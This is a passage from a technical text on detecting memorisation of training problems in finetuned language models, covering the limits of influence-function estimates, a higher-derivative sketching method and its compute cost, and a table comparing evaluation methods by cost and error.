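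Even an exact derivative can miss memorisation. Suppose that for the misprinted version of Natalia's problem, the model gives the answer 74 a probability of 0.01 when the example has weight 0 and 0.99 when it has weight 1, and that the log-odds rise linearly with the weight. Removing the example would raise its loss by about 4.6. But the derivative at weight 1 predicts a rise of only 0.09, because the model fits the answer so well there that a small reduction in weight hardly changes the loss. The estimate is too small by a factor of 50, and the error gets worse the more completely the model has memorised the answer.

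Measuring log-odds instead of loss would fix this example, because the example assumes that log-odds change linearly. In real training, they may not. MAGIC's high scores don't settle the matter, because they are for held-out queries, where removing a small random part of the training data usually has a modest effect.

Memorisation is also hard to detect with influence estimates when the training set contains near-duplicates. The separate influences of five rewordings of a problem can add up to almost nothing, even if the model depends on them as a group.

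Influence methods have two further limits when applied to worked solutions. First, they need a quantity that changes smoothly, and an answer is either right or wrong. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) therefore uses the loss on a completion as a stand-in for correctness. For a target trace, that loss again does not distinguish learning the wording from learning to reach the answer. Second, results from one run may not hold for another. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Those scores measure effects on unseen problems, so an example's effect on itself may well be more consistent.

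*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes using higher derivatives as well as the first. The method trains with random complex-valued changes to the data weights and stores summaries of the higher derivatives, which it later uses to predict the effect of deleting any small set of examples. For an error of $\varepsilon$ with failure probability $\delta$, the preparation takes roughly $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ times as much compute as training. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 300 times as much, ignoring constant factors. By comparison, 100 runs on 70% subsets take 70 times as much compute as one full run.

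Gunn's guarantee also requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly, and he has checked this only in minimal experiments with a tiny model. In the misprint example, the series for the loss converges only for weights above about 0.4, so adding more terms would not predict the loss at a weight of 0.

### Choosing a method for each question

If a developer suspects only a few problems, retraining without them can take much less compute than retraining on 100 random subsets. Suppose the recorded losses suggest that the model learned 20 unrelated problems unusually late. The developer can leave out all 20, together with any close variants, and retrain ten times with different seeds. This takes about $360ND$ of compute and gives each problem ten held-out results, with a standard error of at most 0.16. Removing 20 problems out of 7,500 also changes the training data far less than removing 30%,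 so the result is closer to the original leave-one-out score.

The costs below are for four samples per problem and do not include the original finetuning run.

| Question | Cheapest adequate method | Cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the model on new problems from the same source? | A held-out set | $1.4ND$ for 1,319 problems | Sampling error of about a percentage point |
| Which training problems fail when the prompt changes? | The finished model with an unfamiliar opening on each problem | $8ND$ per opening | The opening may disrupt ordinary problem-solving, or a memorised answer may survive it |
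| Did the model depend on one particular problem? | Ten retrainings without that problem and its close variants | $360ND$, shared by all the problems left out | Variation between runs, and answers memorised in pretraining |
| Which of all the training problems did it probably depend on? | Five-fold cross-fitting | $152ND$ | One run per problem, with a standard error of up to 0.5 |
| Can the model solve a training problem with different numbers? | The finished model on altered problems, with altered unseen problems as a control | $8ND$ per alteration, plus the control | The altered problem may be harder than the original |
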